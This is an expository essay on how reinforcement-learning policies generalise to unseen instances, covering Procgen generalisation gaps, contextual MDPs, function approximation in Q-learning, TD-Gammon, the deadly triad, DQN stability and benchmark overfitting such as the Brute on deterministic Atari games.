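# How reinforcement-learning policies generalise from a finite set of training instances to unseen ones, and what function approximation contributes

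## Training instances, test instances and the generalisation gap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. Researchers use it to train programs that play games, control robots and answer questions. The agent trains on a limited set of problems. Generalisation is how well the behaviour it learned works on problems it has never seen.

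In the game Maze, the player is a mouse whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. The agent sees a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels. A random seed, a number given to the level generator, determines the layout, and the mazes range from 3 by 3 cells to 25 by 25. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Maze in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* as one of the 16 games of Procgen, a suite for measuring generalisation. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a standard agent trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps averaged 9.1 points on those levels and 5.5 on levels drawn from the full range of seeds. Since each maze is worth either 10 points or none, the agent solved about 91% of the training mazes and 55% of the mazes from the full range.

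The 55% overstates how well the agent generalises. When Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent with the picture masked out, it still scored about 5, because many mazes are small enough to solve by wandering around. So most of what the sighted agent had learned from 200 mazes did not help it in new ones. The gap between training and test scores varies a lot between games. In CoinRun, where the player runs and jumps towards a coin at the far right, the same algorithm scored 9.4 on training levels and 8.6 on new ones. In Heist, where the player collects coloured keys to open locks, it scored 7.1 on training levels and 2.5 on new ones.

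### States, rewards and policies

At each time step the environment is in some state, which includes everything that affects what happens next (here, the walls, the mouse and the cheese). The agent takes an action, such as moving left. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that is often zero. A Markov decision process describes one such problem mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent sees only part of the state, its input is called an observation and the process is partially observable.

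The agent's aim is to collect a high return, the sum of rewards from now on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. Procgen experiments usually set $\gamma$ to 0.999, at which a reward 500 steps away still counts for about 60% of its full amount.

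A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function, $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$, is the expected return from a state when following the policy. Another version takes both a state and an action. Because $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Much of reinforcement learning uses this recursion.

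Value-learning methods use it directly. After each step they move the estimate for the state just left towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the state just reached, and the agent then favours the actions with the highest estimates. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself, making an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a policy-gradient method with a brake on it, and it produced all the training and test scores above. Its objective, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is the average of

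$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average from that state, and $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action has positive advantage and had probability 0.5, raising its probability above 0.6 does not increase the objective any further, so large policy changes based on a single batch of experience bring no extra gain. PPO trains a value function alongside the policy to estimate $A$.

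### Contexts, and the gap between two sets of them

One Markov decision process describes one maze. A family of mazes is usually modelled as a contextual Markov decision process, which Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) proposed in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. Their motivating example was websites, where visitors respond differently to the same page depending on their age, location or device, none of which changes during a visit. The model has a set of contexts $C$, a set of states and a set of actions shared by all contexts, and a function that assigns to each context $c$ a decision process $M(c)$ with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting states. In Maze the context is the seed, which can change only between episodes, where an episode is one play of a level from start to finish.

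The model became widely used through *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which uses it to describe about fifty-five test environments in the same terms. The survey treats the context as a part of the state that no action can change, and leaves open whether the agent can observe it. A Procgen agent sees the image but never the seed. In medical treatment, another of the survey's examples, each patient is a context, and the doctor knows some of it from the patient's history and has to infer the rest.

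A test of generalisation then needs two sets of contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$. Write $R(\pi, C)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ averaged over instances with contexts from $C$. The agent may interact only with training instances, and the aim is to make $R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$ as high as possible. The test is zero-shot: no further training takes place on the new instances, although a policy with memory may still adjust its behaviour in the course of an episode. The generalisation gap is

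$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

For the scores above it comes to 3.6 in Maze, 4.6 in Heist and 0.8 in CoinRun.

Kirk and colleagues recommend test return as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, since an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero. The gap also doesn't show how test return compares with chance. For example, in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained a PPO agent on Heist that scored 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on new ones, where random actions score 3.15.

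### New states, new instances, new distributions

In much of the older literature, "generalisation" means how an agent trained in a single environment performs in states of that environment it has not visited, which is narrower than performance on new mazes. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts these states into those the agent can reach by following its own policy, those it would reach only under a different policy, and those it could never reach from the start position, although they are valid states of the game.

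Witty and colleagues tested a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns reward by tracing the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They filled in one segment before play began, which never happens in the real game. Although this left the board slightly closer to completion, if anything, the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude. After changes of this kind, or when the player began from an unfamiliar spot, the agent mostly stood still and often finished the episode without tracing a single segment. Training with 50 random actions at the start of every episode almost doubled the reward on altered boards. Witty and colleagues also note that an agent with a plain table of values could do well in every reachable state just by having visited each one, which few people would call generalising.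 On their account, only performance in unreachable states distinguishes generalising from this kind of memorising.

The states of a new maze cannot be reached during training, because the context, here the maze layout, never changes within an episode. When instances differ only in where the agent starts, a test instance may consist entirely of states the agent could have reached during training. *Explore-Go* (2024) distinguishes these cases as unreachable and reachable generalisation, and argues that in both it helps to learn good behaviour in as many reachable states as possible, including those the best policy would never visit.

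In the standard Procgen protocol, the 200 training levels are drawn at random from the same distribution as the test levels. Supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, normally makes the same assumption. If the agent trained on every level, the training and test sets would be identical and the gap would be zero. Apart from luck in the draw, any gap therefore comes from the agent fitting itself to those 200 levels in particular.

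That interpretation fails when the test instances come from a different distribution than the training instances. A robot may train in simulation and then work in a real warehouse, or a car may train in one city and drive in another. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) represents this with two different distributions over the physics parameters, $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{eval}}$. A gap can then arise because the test instances are harder or because they require behaviour that no training instance rewarded. The gap can also be small because the test instances are easy.

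"Different distribution" also covers a range of cases. Suppose a simulated robot trains with light loads on every kind of floor, but with heavy loads only on rough floors. A heavy load on a slippery floor is then a new combination of familiar values, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. A load heavier than any in training is extrapolation. Recent work often reports results for interpolation and for extrapolation, the harder case, separately. For instance, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses one set of contexts for training, a second for tests inside the training range and a third for tests outside it. Procgen does not allow this separation, because a seed fixes everything about a level at once and the experimenter can choose only how many seeds to train on. A small gap on Procgen is therefore evidence about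 new levels from the same generator, but provides very little evidence about other kinds of generalisation.

### Why the instances must have something in common

The definition of a contextual decision process doesn't restrict how its instances relate to each other, and without such a restriction, generalisation is impossible. For example, every level of a game might show two doors and a unique pattern on the wall, with a prize behind one of the doors. An agent that trains on 200 levels can learn all 200 answers. But for every way of placing the prizes, there is another that matches it on the training levels and puts the prize behind the other door on level 201. The agent's training would be the same in both cases, so it would behave the same on level 201. If it picks the right door with probability $q$ in one case, it does so with probability $1-q$ in the other, for an average of one half.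 A bigger network, a better algorithm or another thousand training levels wouldn't change that average on an unseen level.

This is the reasoning behind the "no free lunch" theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains the best-known one, which states that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible two-way classification problems. Kirk and colleagues expect some analogue to hold for reinforcement learning, so a method that helps on one family of instances may hurt on another. They do not prove this, but families like the two-door game are easy to construct.

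The theorem depends on giving every possible problem equal weight, and almost all possible problems are patternless. Of all strings of zeros and ones of a given length, at most one in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. Real data have more structure. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of ordinary image and tabular datasets far below the size that random labels would need, and they argue that neural networks favour the same kind of simple patterns. Their evidence comes from classification and language models, so it applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy. The analogy is hardly needed for Procgen, because one program generates all the levels of a game and the same rules of movement apply in each.

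It is hard to say how much instances must share for a policy to generalise, but similarity alone does not guarantee it. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, considered instances that have the same states and actions, nearly the same rewards and transition probabilities, and a single policy that is close to optimal from the starting state of every one. They proved that, in the worst case, the number of trial steps needed to generalise cannot be bounded by a polynomial in the number of actions, the episode length and the dimension of the state description, even when each instance is easy to solve by itself. The difficulty arises because the shared policy need not be close to optimal from states off its path, where the best action may differ between instances. They give an efficient algorithm for the case where one policy is close to optimal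 from every state in every instance, at least when transitions are deterministic and the same across instances. The negative result concerns instances built to be difficult, and it gives no reason to think that mazes are among them.

Useful assumptions tend to be more specific. One is that many different images correspond to a few underlying situations, so the agent can ignore the background colour. Another is that the state splits into parts, such as separate objects, each of which affects only a few of the others. Hallak and colleagues noted that without such assumptions, an agent that can observe which of $K$ contexts it is in learns $K$ separate models. These models don't help with context $K+1$. To act sensibly there, the agent has to treat some of the new states like states it already knows, and which ones it treats alike depends on how it stores what it has learned.

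## From tables of values to neural networks

The simplest way to store what an agent has learned is a table with a separate number for every action in every state. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, fills in such a table by trial and error. The entry $Q(s,a)$ is an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes that action, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it makes the update

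$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The temporal-difference error $\delta$ is the gap between the old estimate and a target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which uses the estimate for the best action in the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the update closes. Because the target contains an estimate, Q-learning is a bootstrapping method.

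The update changes only the entry for $(s,a)$. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks towards zero at a suitable pace, the table converges to the correct values. But what the agent learns in one state can affect the entry for another only if the agent later passes from the second state to the first.

### A goal on a line

Suppose ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, lie on a line. The agent can step left or right, and a step into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. Entering the goal cell $g$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step into the goal is worth 1, the step before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. The agent can see where the goal is, and each choice of $g$ is one instance. Training uses goals 2, 5 and 8, and the test uses goal 6.

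Each state pairs the agent's cell with the goal, so the table has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries. All entries start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first time the agent steps right from cell 4 with the goal at 5, that entry rises to 0.5. The next time it steps right from cell 3 with the same goal, the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the entry for cell 3 rises to 0.225. Over many episodes, the updates spread to cells farther from the goal, until the table holds good values for all three training goals.

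Training changes at most 54 of the 200 entries, and none of these are for the goal at 6. Every action value for that goal is therefore still zero when the test begins, however long the agent trains. If the agent breaks ties at random, it takes 42 steps on average to reach the goal from cell 0, although the shortest path is 6 steps. If it breaks ties by going left, it never reaches the goal from cells 0 to 5.

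### How one update changes other states

A function approximator replaces the table with a formula $Q_\theta(s,a)$, whose parameters $\theta$ can affect many states at once. Q-learning then adjusts the parameters:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$ lists how strongly the estimate responds to a small change in each parameter. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derive what this update does to the estimate for some other state and action $(\bar s,\bar a)$. For a small change in the parameters,

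$$Q_{\theta'}(\bar s,\bar a) \approx Q_\theta(\bar s,\bar a) + \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(\bar s,\bar a)^{\top}(\theta' - \theta)$$

Substituting the update for $\theta' - \theta$ gives

$$Q_{\theta'}(\bar s,\bar a) - Q_\theta(\bar s,\bar a) \approx \alpha\,\delta\; \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(\bar s,\bar a)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

Updating the estimate at one state changes the estimate at another by an amount approximately proportional to the dot product of their gradients with respect to the model's parameters, known as the neural tangent kernel. The two estimates move in the same direction if the product is positive and in opposite directions if it is negative. If it is zero, the other estimate does not change. In a linear model, where the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, the gradient is the list of features, so the product measures how much the two states' features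 overlap, and the formula is exact.

People usually call the change at the other state generalisation when it helps and interference when it harms, but the mechanism is the same. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) therefore uses "interference" for the gradient product itself, whatever its effect.

On the line, a single parameter is enough for good behaviour. Write $c$ for the agent's cell, count a step right as $a = +1$ and a step left as $a = -1$, and let

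$$Q_\theta(c,g,a) = \theta \cdot a \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g-c)$$

The gradient is $+1$ for every step towards a goal and $-1$ for every step away from one, in all ten instances. The first time the agent enters any goal, $\theta$ rises from 0 to 0.5, which raises the estimate for every step towards any goal to 0.5 and lowers the estimate for every step away to −0.5. From then on the agent walks straight to goal 6, which it has never seen. Later updates change the size of $\theta$, but at this learning rate they cannot make it negative. These estimates are good enough for choosing an action, which only requires ranking left and right correctly, but they are poor estimates of return because a goal nine steps away gets the same value as an adjacent one.

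If the model has a separate weight for each combination of cell, goal and action, it is still a function approximator, a linear one with 200 features, exactly one of which is on at a time. But different combinations share no features, so their gradient product is zero and the update is the same as the table's. The model therefore fails on goal 6 exactly as the table did.

Sharing parameters can also do harm. Suppose the model has weights for the cell and the action but none for the goal. Learning from a step right from cell 4 into the goal at cell 5 then also raises the value of stepping right from cell 4 when the goal is at cell 2, even though that step leads away from the goal. Experience with the goal at cell 2 will push the same weight back down.

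A table can also generalise if its rows stand for something other than exact states. Suppose the agent keeps a table over the offset $g - c$. The three training goals produce every offset from −7 to 8, and goal 6 needs only those from −3 to 6, so the agent already has a correct value for each step towards goal 6. With the goal at 9, it would lack an entry only for cell 0, where the offset is 9. Generalisation therefore depends on the representation, meaning which states share parameters or entries. A table over good features generalises better than a neural network that treats every pair of cell and goal as unrelated. Neural networks are useful because they can find features when nobody knows which ones to supply. But a large enough network can represent both the sign rule and the 200 separate weights, and both fit the training goals well enough to act correctly on them.

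### TD-Gammon

Backgammon has too many positions to store in a plain table. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) puts the number at over $10^{20}$. Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, instead evaluated positions with a neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. In the first experiments, the input was just the number of checkers at each location. The network estimated each side's chances of a single win and of a double win.

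The program learned by playing against itself, starting from random weights. On each turn it evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the best one. After each move it adjusted the weights $w$ to bring its earlier estimates $Y$ closer to its newest one:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

At the end of the game, the actual result replaced $Y_{t+1}$. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a correction reaches. At $\lambda = 0$ the correction affects only the latest estimate, and at $\lambda = 1$ it reaches every earlier position at full strength.

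A network with 40 hidden units (units between the input and the output), trained on 200,000 games with the raw board as input, played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games using hand-designed features. Adding those features to the new network made it much stronger. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991, and version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 then lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. These samples are small for a game with dice, but the results agree with the experts' own analysis of the program's moves. Top players also changed how they play some opening rolls after seeing the program's evaluations.

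Human games last about 50 to 60 moves. At that length, 200,000 games contain roughly ten million positions, about one for every ten trillion possible positions. After the opening, then, nearly every position the program evaluated must have been new to it.

TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, though choosing between good moves often requires much finer distinctions. Tesauro attributes its ability to choose well anyway to the similarity of the candidate positions on any one turn, which are all a single move away from the same board. The network therefore misjudges them all by about the same amount, and the errors cancel when it compares them. The sign model on the line can also choose well with crude values, for a related reason.

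Tesauro also credits the game. The dice forced the program into a wide variety of positions and make the chance of winning change smoothly as the board changes. In the first few thousand games, the network learned rules that are linear in the raw input, such as "exposed checkers are bad", and these alone made it better than a typical human beginner. Tesauro expected such rules to be less useful in chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it.

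Backgammon has only one starting position and one set of rules, so all of this generalisation is to new states of a single game. It is evidence that a network can extend learned values to unfamiliar positions, though the conditions happened to be favourable.

### Smooth approximators and coarse coding

Similar successes in other games were slow to appear. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Boyan and Moore (1995) took this as a hint that the combination does not always work well, and tested it on problems small enough that they could check the answers. In one, the agent moves around a unit square in steps of 0.05, with a penalty of 0.5 per step, until it reaches the top right corner. The lowest possible total penalty from the point $(x,y)$ is $20 - 10x - 10y$, whose graph is a tilted plane.

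For each state in a sample, their method considered a step in each of the four directions, added the step's cost to the current estimate for the state it led to, and kept the lowest total. It then fitted the approximator to these totals and repeated the process.

With a quadratic formula, the method diverged, meaning that the estimates never stopped changing, and the final policy led away from the goal. This happened even though a quadratic can represent a tilted plane exactly. In the early rounds, the correct totals are flat over most of the square and drop only near the goal. A quadratic that bends down at the goal corner and stays flat in the middle also has to dip at the opposite corner, where it underestimates the total. In the next round, stepping further from the goal appears to lower the total for states near that corner, so the dip deepens.

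Boyan and Moore reported results for eight combinations of task and approximator, four of which diverged. A neural network diverged on two of the three tasks. A method that fits only nearby points also diverged on a version of the square with penalties for entering puddles, even though it could fit the correct values almost perfectly. An approximator must therefore handle the intermediate values that arise during learning as well as the final ones. Boyan and Moore proposed rollouts as a remedy, in which the program simulates the current policy all the way to the goal and accepts a state's estimate only if the simulation confirms it. With rollouts, they got near-optimal policies on every combination they had tested.

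Sutton (1996), in a reply also titled *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, obtained good results on all three of their tasks without rollouts. He used coarse coding, which covers the state space with several overlapping grids, called tilings, slightly offset from one another. Each state lies in exactly one tile of each tiling, and each tile has one weight per action. The value of an action in a state is the sum of that action's weights over the tiles containing the state. For the puddle task, he used five tilings of 5 by 5 tiles.

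For the same action, the gradient product is then the number of tiles that two states share. States a short step apart share most of their five tiles, and states further apart than the width of a tile share none. An error at one corner of the square therefore cannot directly disturb the estimate at the opposite corner, whereas it did with the quadratic formula.

Sutton also changed how the agent learned. Boyan and Moore had updated a fixed sample of states, whereas Sutton's agent updated the states it met while acting and learned the value of the policy it was following. Sutton named the approximator and the online learning as the most important differences from their work. Because he changed both at once, the results don't show how much each contributed.

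Coarse coding generalises to nearby states, whether or not they need the same action. Suppose each tile on the line covers two neighbouring cells and two neighbouring goals. An agent in cell 1 with the goal at 6 shares a tile with cell 1 and goal 5, where it learned to go right, so it acts correctly. In cell 5, right beside the goal, its action depends on the tile boundaries. If cell 5 shares a tile with cell 4, the agent goes right. If it shares one with cell 6, the agent wrongly goes left, because that is what it learned to do in cell 6 when the goal was at 5. More tilings would reduce the problem, but states with similar coordinates can still need opposite actions.

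Leaving some of the coordinates out helps. Sutton's largest task was the acrobot, a two-part robot that swings like a gymnast on a bar and is described by two angles and two speeds. He used 48 tilings, 36 of which ignored at least one of these four numbers, so two states could share tiles even if they differed greatly in a number that a tiling ignored.

Sutton also compared learning from complete outcomes, as rollouts do, with bootstrapping, which learns partly from estimates. Performance on the puddle and car tasks, and on two others, was worst at $\lambda = 1$, where the learner relies only on actual outcomes. Removing bootstrapping protects against divergence, but it made learning noticeably worse in these experiments.

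### Why the estimates can diverge

At about the same time, *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) presented what became the standard counterexample. In it, all rewards are zero and a linear model can represent the correct values exactly, yet the model's weights grow without limit. The learner updates every state equally often, although an agent moving through the problem would soon end up in one state and stay there.

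Two cells of the line are enough to show how this happens. Put the goal at 5 and consider a policy that always moves right. A badly chosen model gives cell 3 the value $\theta$ and cell 4 the value $2\theta$. Suppose the data contain only steps from cell 3 to cell 4. The target for cell 3 is then $0.9 \times 2\theta = 1.8\theta$, so the error is $0.8\theta$ and the update is

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \cdot 0.8\,\theta = (1 + 0.8\alpha)\,\theta$$

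Each update raises the estimate for cell 3 but raises the target by nearly twice as much. With a learning rate of 0.1, $\theta$ grows by 8% per update and by a factor of more than 2,000 in a hundred updates, although no return in this problem exceeds 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a two-state example of the same kind in which every reward is zero. The correct weight is therefore zero, but the updates push any other weight further from it.

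This growth requires three features of the set-up, and removing any one of them stops it. The first is the shared parameter. With a table instead, updates at cell 3 do not change the entry for cell 4, and the estimate for cell 3 settles at 0.9 times that entry. The second is bootstrapping. Without it, the target for cell 3 is the actual return, 0.9, and $\theta$ settles there. The third is off-policy data, meaning data that do not come from following the policy under evaluation. An agent that follows the policy goes from cell 3 to cell 4 and then into the goal, where the reward of 1 pulls $2\theta$ back towards 1. Updating both cells equally often brings $\theta$ to 0.625. The resulting values, 0.625 and 1.25, are stable but inaccurate (the correct ones are 0.9 and 1). Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy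 data the "deadly triad".

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, turned the point about data into a theorem. They considered a fixed policy, a linear model and data from one continuous run of that policy. Under mild conditions, temporal-difference learning then converges with probability 1. In a measure of error that weights each state by how often the policy visits it, the final estimates satisfy

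$$\text{final error} \le \frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma} \times \text{smallest error the model could achieve}$$

The factor is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0$, and 1 when $\lambda = 1$. The bound can be very loose. In the two-cell example, the error at $\theta = 0.625$ is only about 4% larger than at the best possible fit, $\theta = 0.58$. The bound is tighter for learning from complete outcomes, whereas bootstrapping did better in Sutton's experiments. These results are compatible because the bound applies to the error after learning has converged, while the experiments measured performance during the first few dozen trials.

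The proof splits each round of learning into two steps, bootstrapping and fitting the model to the resulting targets. Bootstrapping brings any two sets of estimates closer together, because it multiplies the difference at the next state by $\gamma$. Fitting does not push them apart, as long as distance is measured with the same weights in both steps. If states appear in the data at frequencies other than those the policy produces, fitting can increase the distance by more than bootstrapping reduces it. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that for any way of sampling states independently of the policy's dynamics, there is a problem and a linear model for which learning diverges. They credit Sutton with prompting this work by observing that one of the known counterexamples disappears if the agent samples states by moving through them.

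*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that tabular updates are stable regardless of how often each state comes up, provided the targets are right, but that function approximation loses this property.

*Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (Gordon, 1995) proved convergence for approximators such as k-nearest-neighbour, which estimates a value by averaging nearby stored values. An average cannot exaggerate differences between its inputs, so it avoids the dip that made the quadratic formula fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (Gordon, 2000) examined two methods whose policy changes as they learn, including one that TD-Gammon used. With a linear model, their weights may oscillate forever but stay bounded.

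None of these proofs covers neural networks. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear model that diverges even when its training data come from the policy being evaluated. It has three states and one parameter, and its possible value estimates form a spiral, so each correction towards the right answer leads to a point further out. They called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether the same could happen with neural networks.

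### Deep Q-networks and stability

The deep Q-network (DQN), whose best-known version DeepMind published in 2015, combined all three parts of the triad. It used Q-learning, which bootstraps and is off-policy, with a deep neural network that received the screen pixels and the score. It learned 49 Atari games with a single design and reached a level comparable to that of a professional games tester.

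DQN had two main safeguards, experience replay and a target network. With experience replay, the agent stores its past steps and learns from random samples of them, so consecutive updates don't all come from the same stretch of play. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, switching this off caused a severe drop in performance. The target network is an older copy of the network that computes the targets and changes only occasionally. On the two cells above, it would hold the target still for a while instead of letting it grow with each update. It would not prevent the divergence, because each new copy would start from a larger $\theta$.

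Replay looks like a strange cure for the triad, since old steps come from old policies and make the data more off-policy. Achiam and colleagues offer a way to see why it can still help. For small steps, they write the effect of an average update on the whole list of Q-values as

$$Q_{\text{new}} \approx Q + \alpha\,K D\,(\mathcal{T}Q - Q)$$

The matrix $K$ holds the gradient products between every two state-action pairs, $D$ holds how often each pair appears in the data, and $\mathcal{T}Q$ holds the bootstrapped targets. If a pair never appears in the data, its entry in $D$ is zero, and its estimate changes only through generalisation from other pairs. If generalisation pushes that estimate slightly too high, bootstrapping passes the excess on to pairs that do appear, and their updates push the missing pair's estimate up again. A broader store of experience leaves fewer missing pairs where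 this loop can start. Achiam and colleagues conjecture that this is why some later methods with very large stores are stable.

The same formula shows a conflict between stability and generalisation. Achiam and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, learning is stable if each state-action pair's effect on itself far outweighs the combined effect of all the others. With a discount of 0.99, that combined effect can be at most about 0.5% as large as the pair's effect on itself. A table over exact states easily meets this condition if the agent tries every state-action pair, because all the other effects are zero. The sign model on the line violates it as badly as possible, since every step affects every other step at full strength, yet it learns the right behaviour. The condition is therefore sufficient for stability but not necessary, and Achiam and colleagues call it extremely restrictive.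 Still, the surest way to satisfy it is to stop generalising. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that networks trained by temporal-difference learning do drift towards updates like those of a lookup table.

Most stabilising methods from the years after DQN change the data or the targets. Some collect far more experience, while others limit the size of each error or combine two value estimates to counter overestimation. Achiam and colleagues instead addressed $K$ with PreQN, an algorithm that rescales the errors in each batch to cancel the effects that updates for different states have on each other. On a standard set of simulated robot tasks, PreQN learned stably and scored near or above the best methods of the time, without target networks or the other usual safeguards. It requires a lot of computation, and it cancels these effects only within a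 batch.

These methods have made deep value learning usable, but it still has no general guarantee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the interaction of the three ingredients the central open problem in reinforcement learning theory. It says practitioners keep all three because large problems need approximation, bootstrapping allows learning from single steps, and off-policy learning makes old data reusable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places deep Q-learning "near the deadly triad" and describes another difficulty. The network's targets keep changing because the network determines the policy, the policy determines the data, and the data determine the targets. *Learning to Play* (2026) recommends on-policy methods where convergence is a concern. PPO fits that description, since it learns from recent data produced by its own policy.

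A learner can be stable on its training instances and still fail on new ones, as the table on the line does when it converges perfectly but is useless on goal 6. DQN's results could not reveal this kind of failure, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and tested it on the same game, with only the starting conditions varying between test episodes. A high score could come from a policy that works throughout the game or from habits that work only along familiar paths, like those of the Amidar agent that mostly stood still after a small change to the board. Experiments with separate test levels later confirmed that networks can memorise the levels they train on.

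## Separate test levels, and how many training levels are enough

Until the late 2010s, researchers usually scored a reinforcement-learning agent in the environment where it had trained. Supervised learning had long relied on separate test data, but this seemed less necessary in reinforcement learning because a simulator can produce unlimited fresh experience.

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, warned that scores from a single environment can mislead, mainly because of how people design learning algorithms. A designer with a simulator can try any number of features, starting values and learning rates, and gradually build knowledge of that one environment into the algorithm. In the extreme case, a program with the best policy for a familiar benchmark written into it would beat every program that has to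 learn. Whiteson and colleagues called this environment overfitting and proposed testing algorithms on many environments drawn at random from a stated distribution.

They tried this with tile coding, the overlapping grids that Sutton had used, which requires the range of each state variable. They made random variants of three standard problems by stretching, shifting and inverting the numbers the agent observes. For each problem, they tuned the methods on 25 variants and tested them on 100 others. A version that determined the ranges itself did about as well as one given the correct ranges, and much better than one with a single range wide enough for every variant. On one fixed problem, the designer could have entered the correct range by hand, and the self-adjusting version would have shown no advantage.

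The agents in these tests still learned from scratch in every new environment, for 70,000 steps, so the tests measured the learning algorithm rather than a finished policy. More data reduce a policy's overfitting to its training data only if they contain new situations, and many popular benchmarks offered few. Whiteson and colleagues thought that such overfitting was typically not a concern in reinforcement learning, because an evaluator can always generate more data.

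### The Brute

The Arcade Learning Environment, the emulator that most researchers used for Atari games, was deterministic. The original console had no source of random numbers, so each game began in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick movements always had the same outcome. An agent could score well by finding one good sequence and repeating it.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that does this, called the Brute. It builds a tree in which each node stands for one complete history, meaning all the actions and screens since the start of the game, and records what happened after each action tried there. Because the game is deterministic, one try per action is enough. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the tree to find the highest-scoring path, then follows that path, occasionally taking a random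 action in search of a better one. It doesn't really need the screens, because the actions alone determine them. In effect the Brute is a table with a separate row for every history, so it shares no information between two histories that lead to identical screens.

Marc Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2015 that the Brute, though crude, beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN on five games, using a different protocol and 50 million frames of play per game. The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix (6,909 against 3,501) and Space Invaders (1,432 against 673). DQN scored higher in the other three games, most clearly in Freeway, where it scored 32.2 and the Brute scored 1.1.

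Machado and colleagues then repeated the comparison with "sticky actions": at each time step, with probability 0.25, the emulator repeats the previous action instead of taking the agent's new one. A memorised sequence of 20 actions, each different from the one before, then has only a $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, chance of running as planned. The Brute's score fell to 308 in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders, while DQN's scores hardly changed (3,123 and 687).

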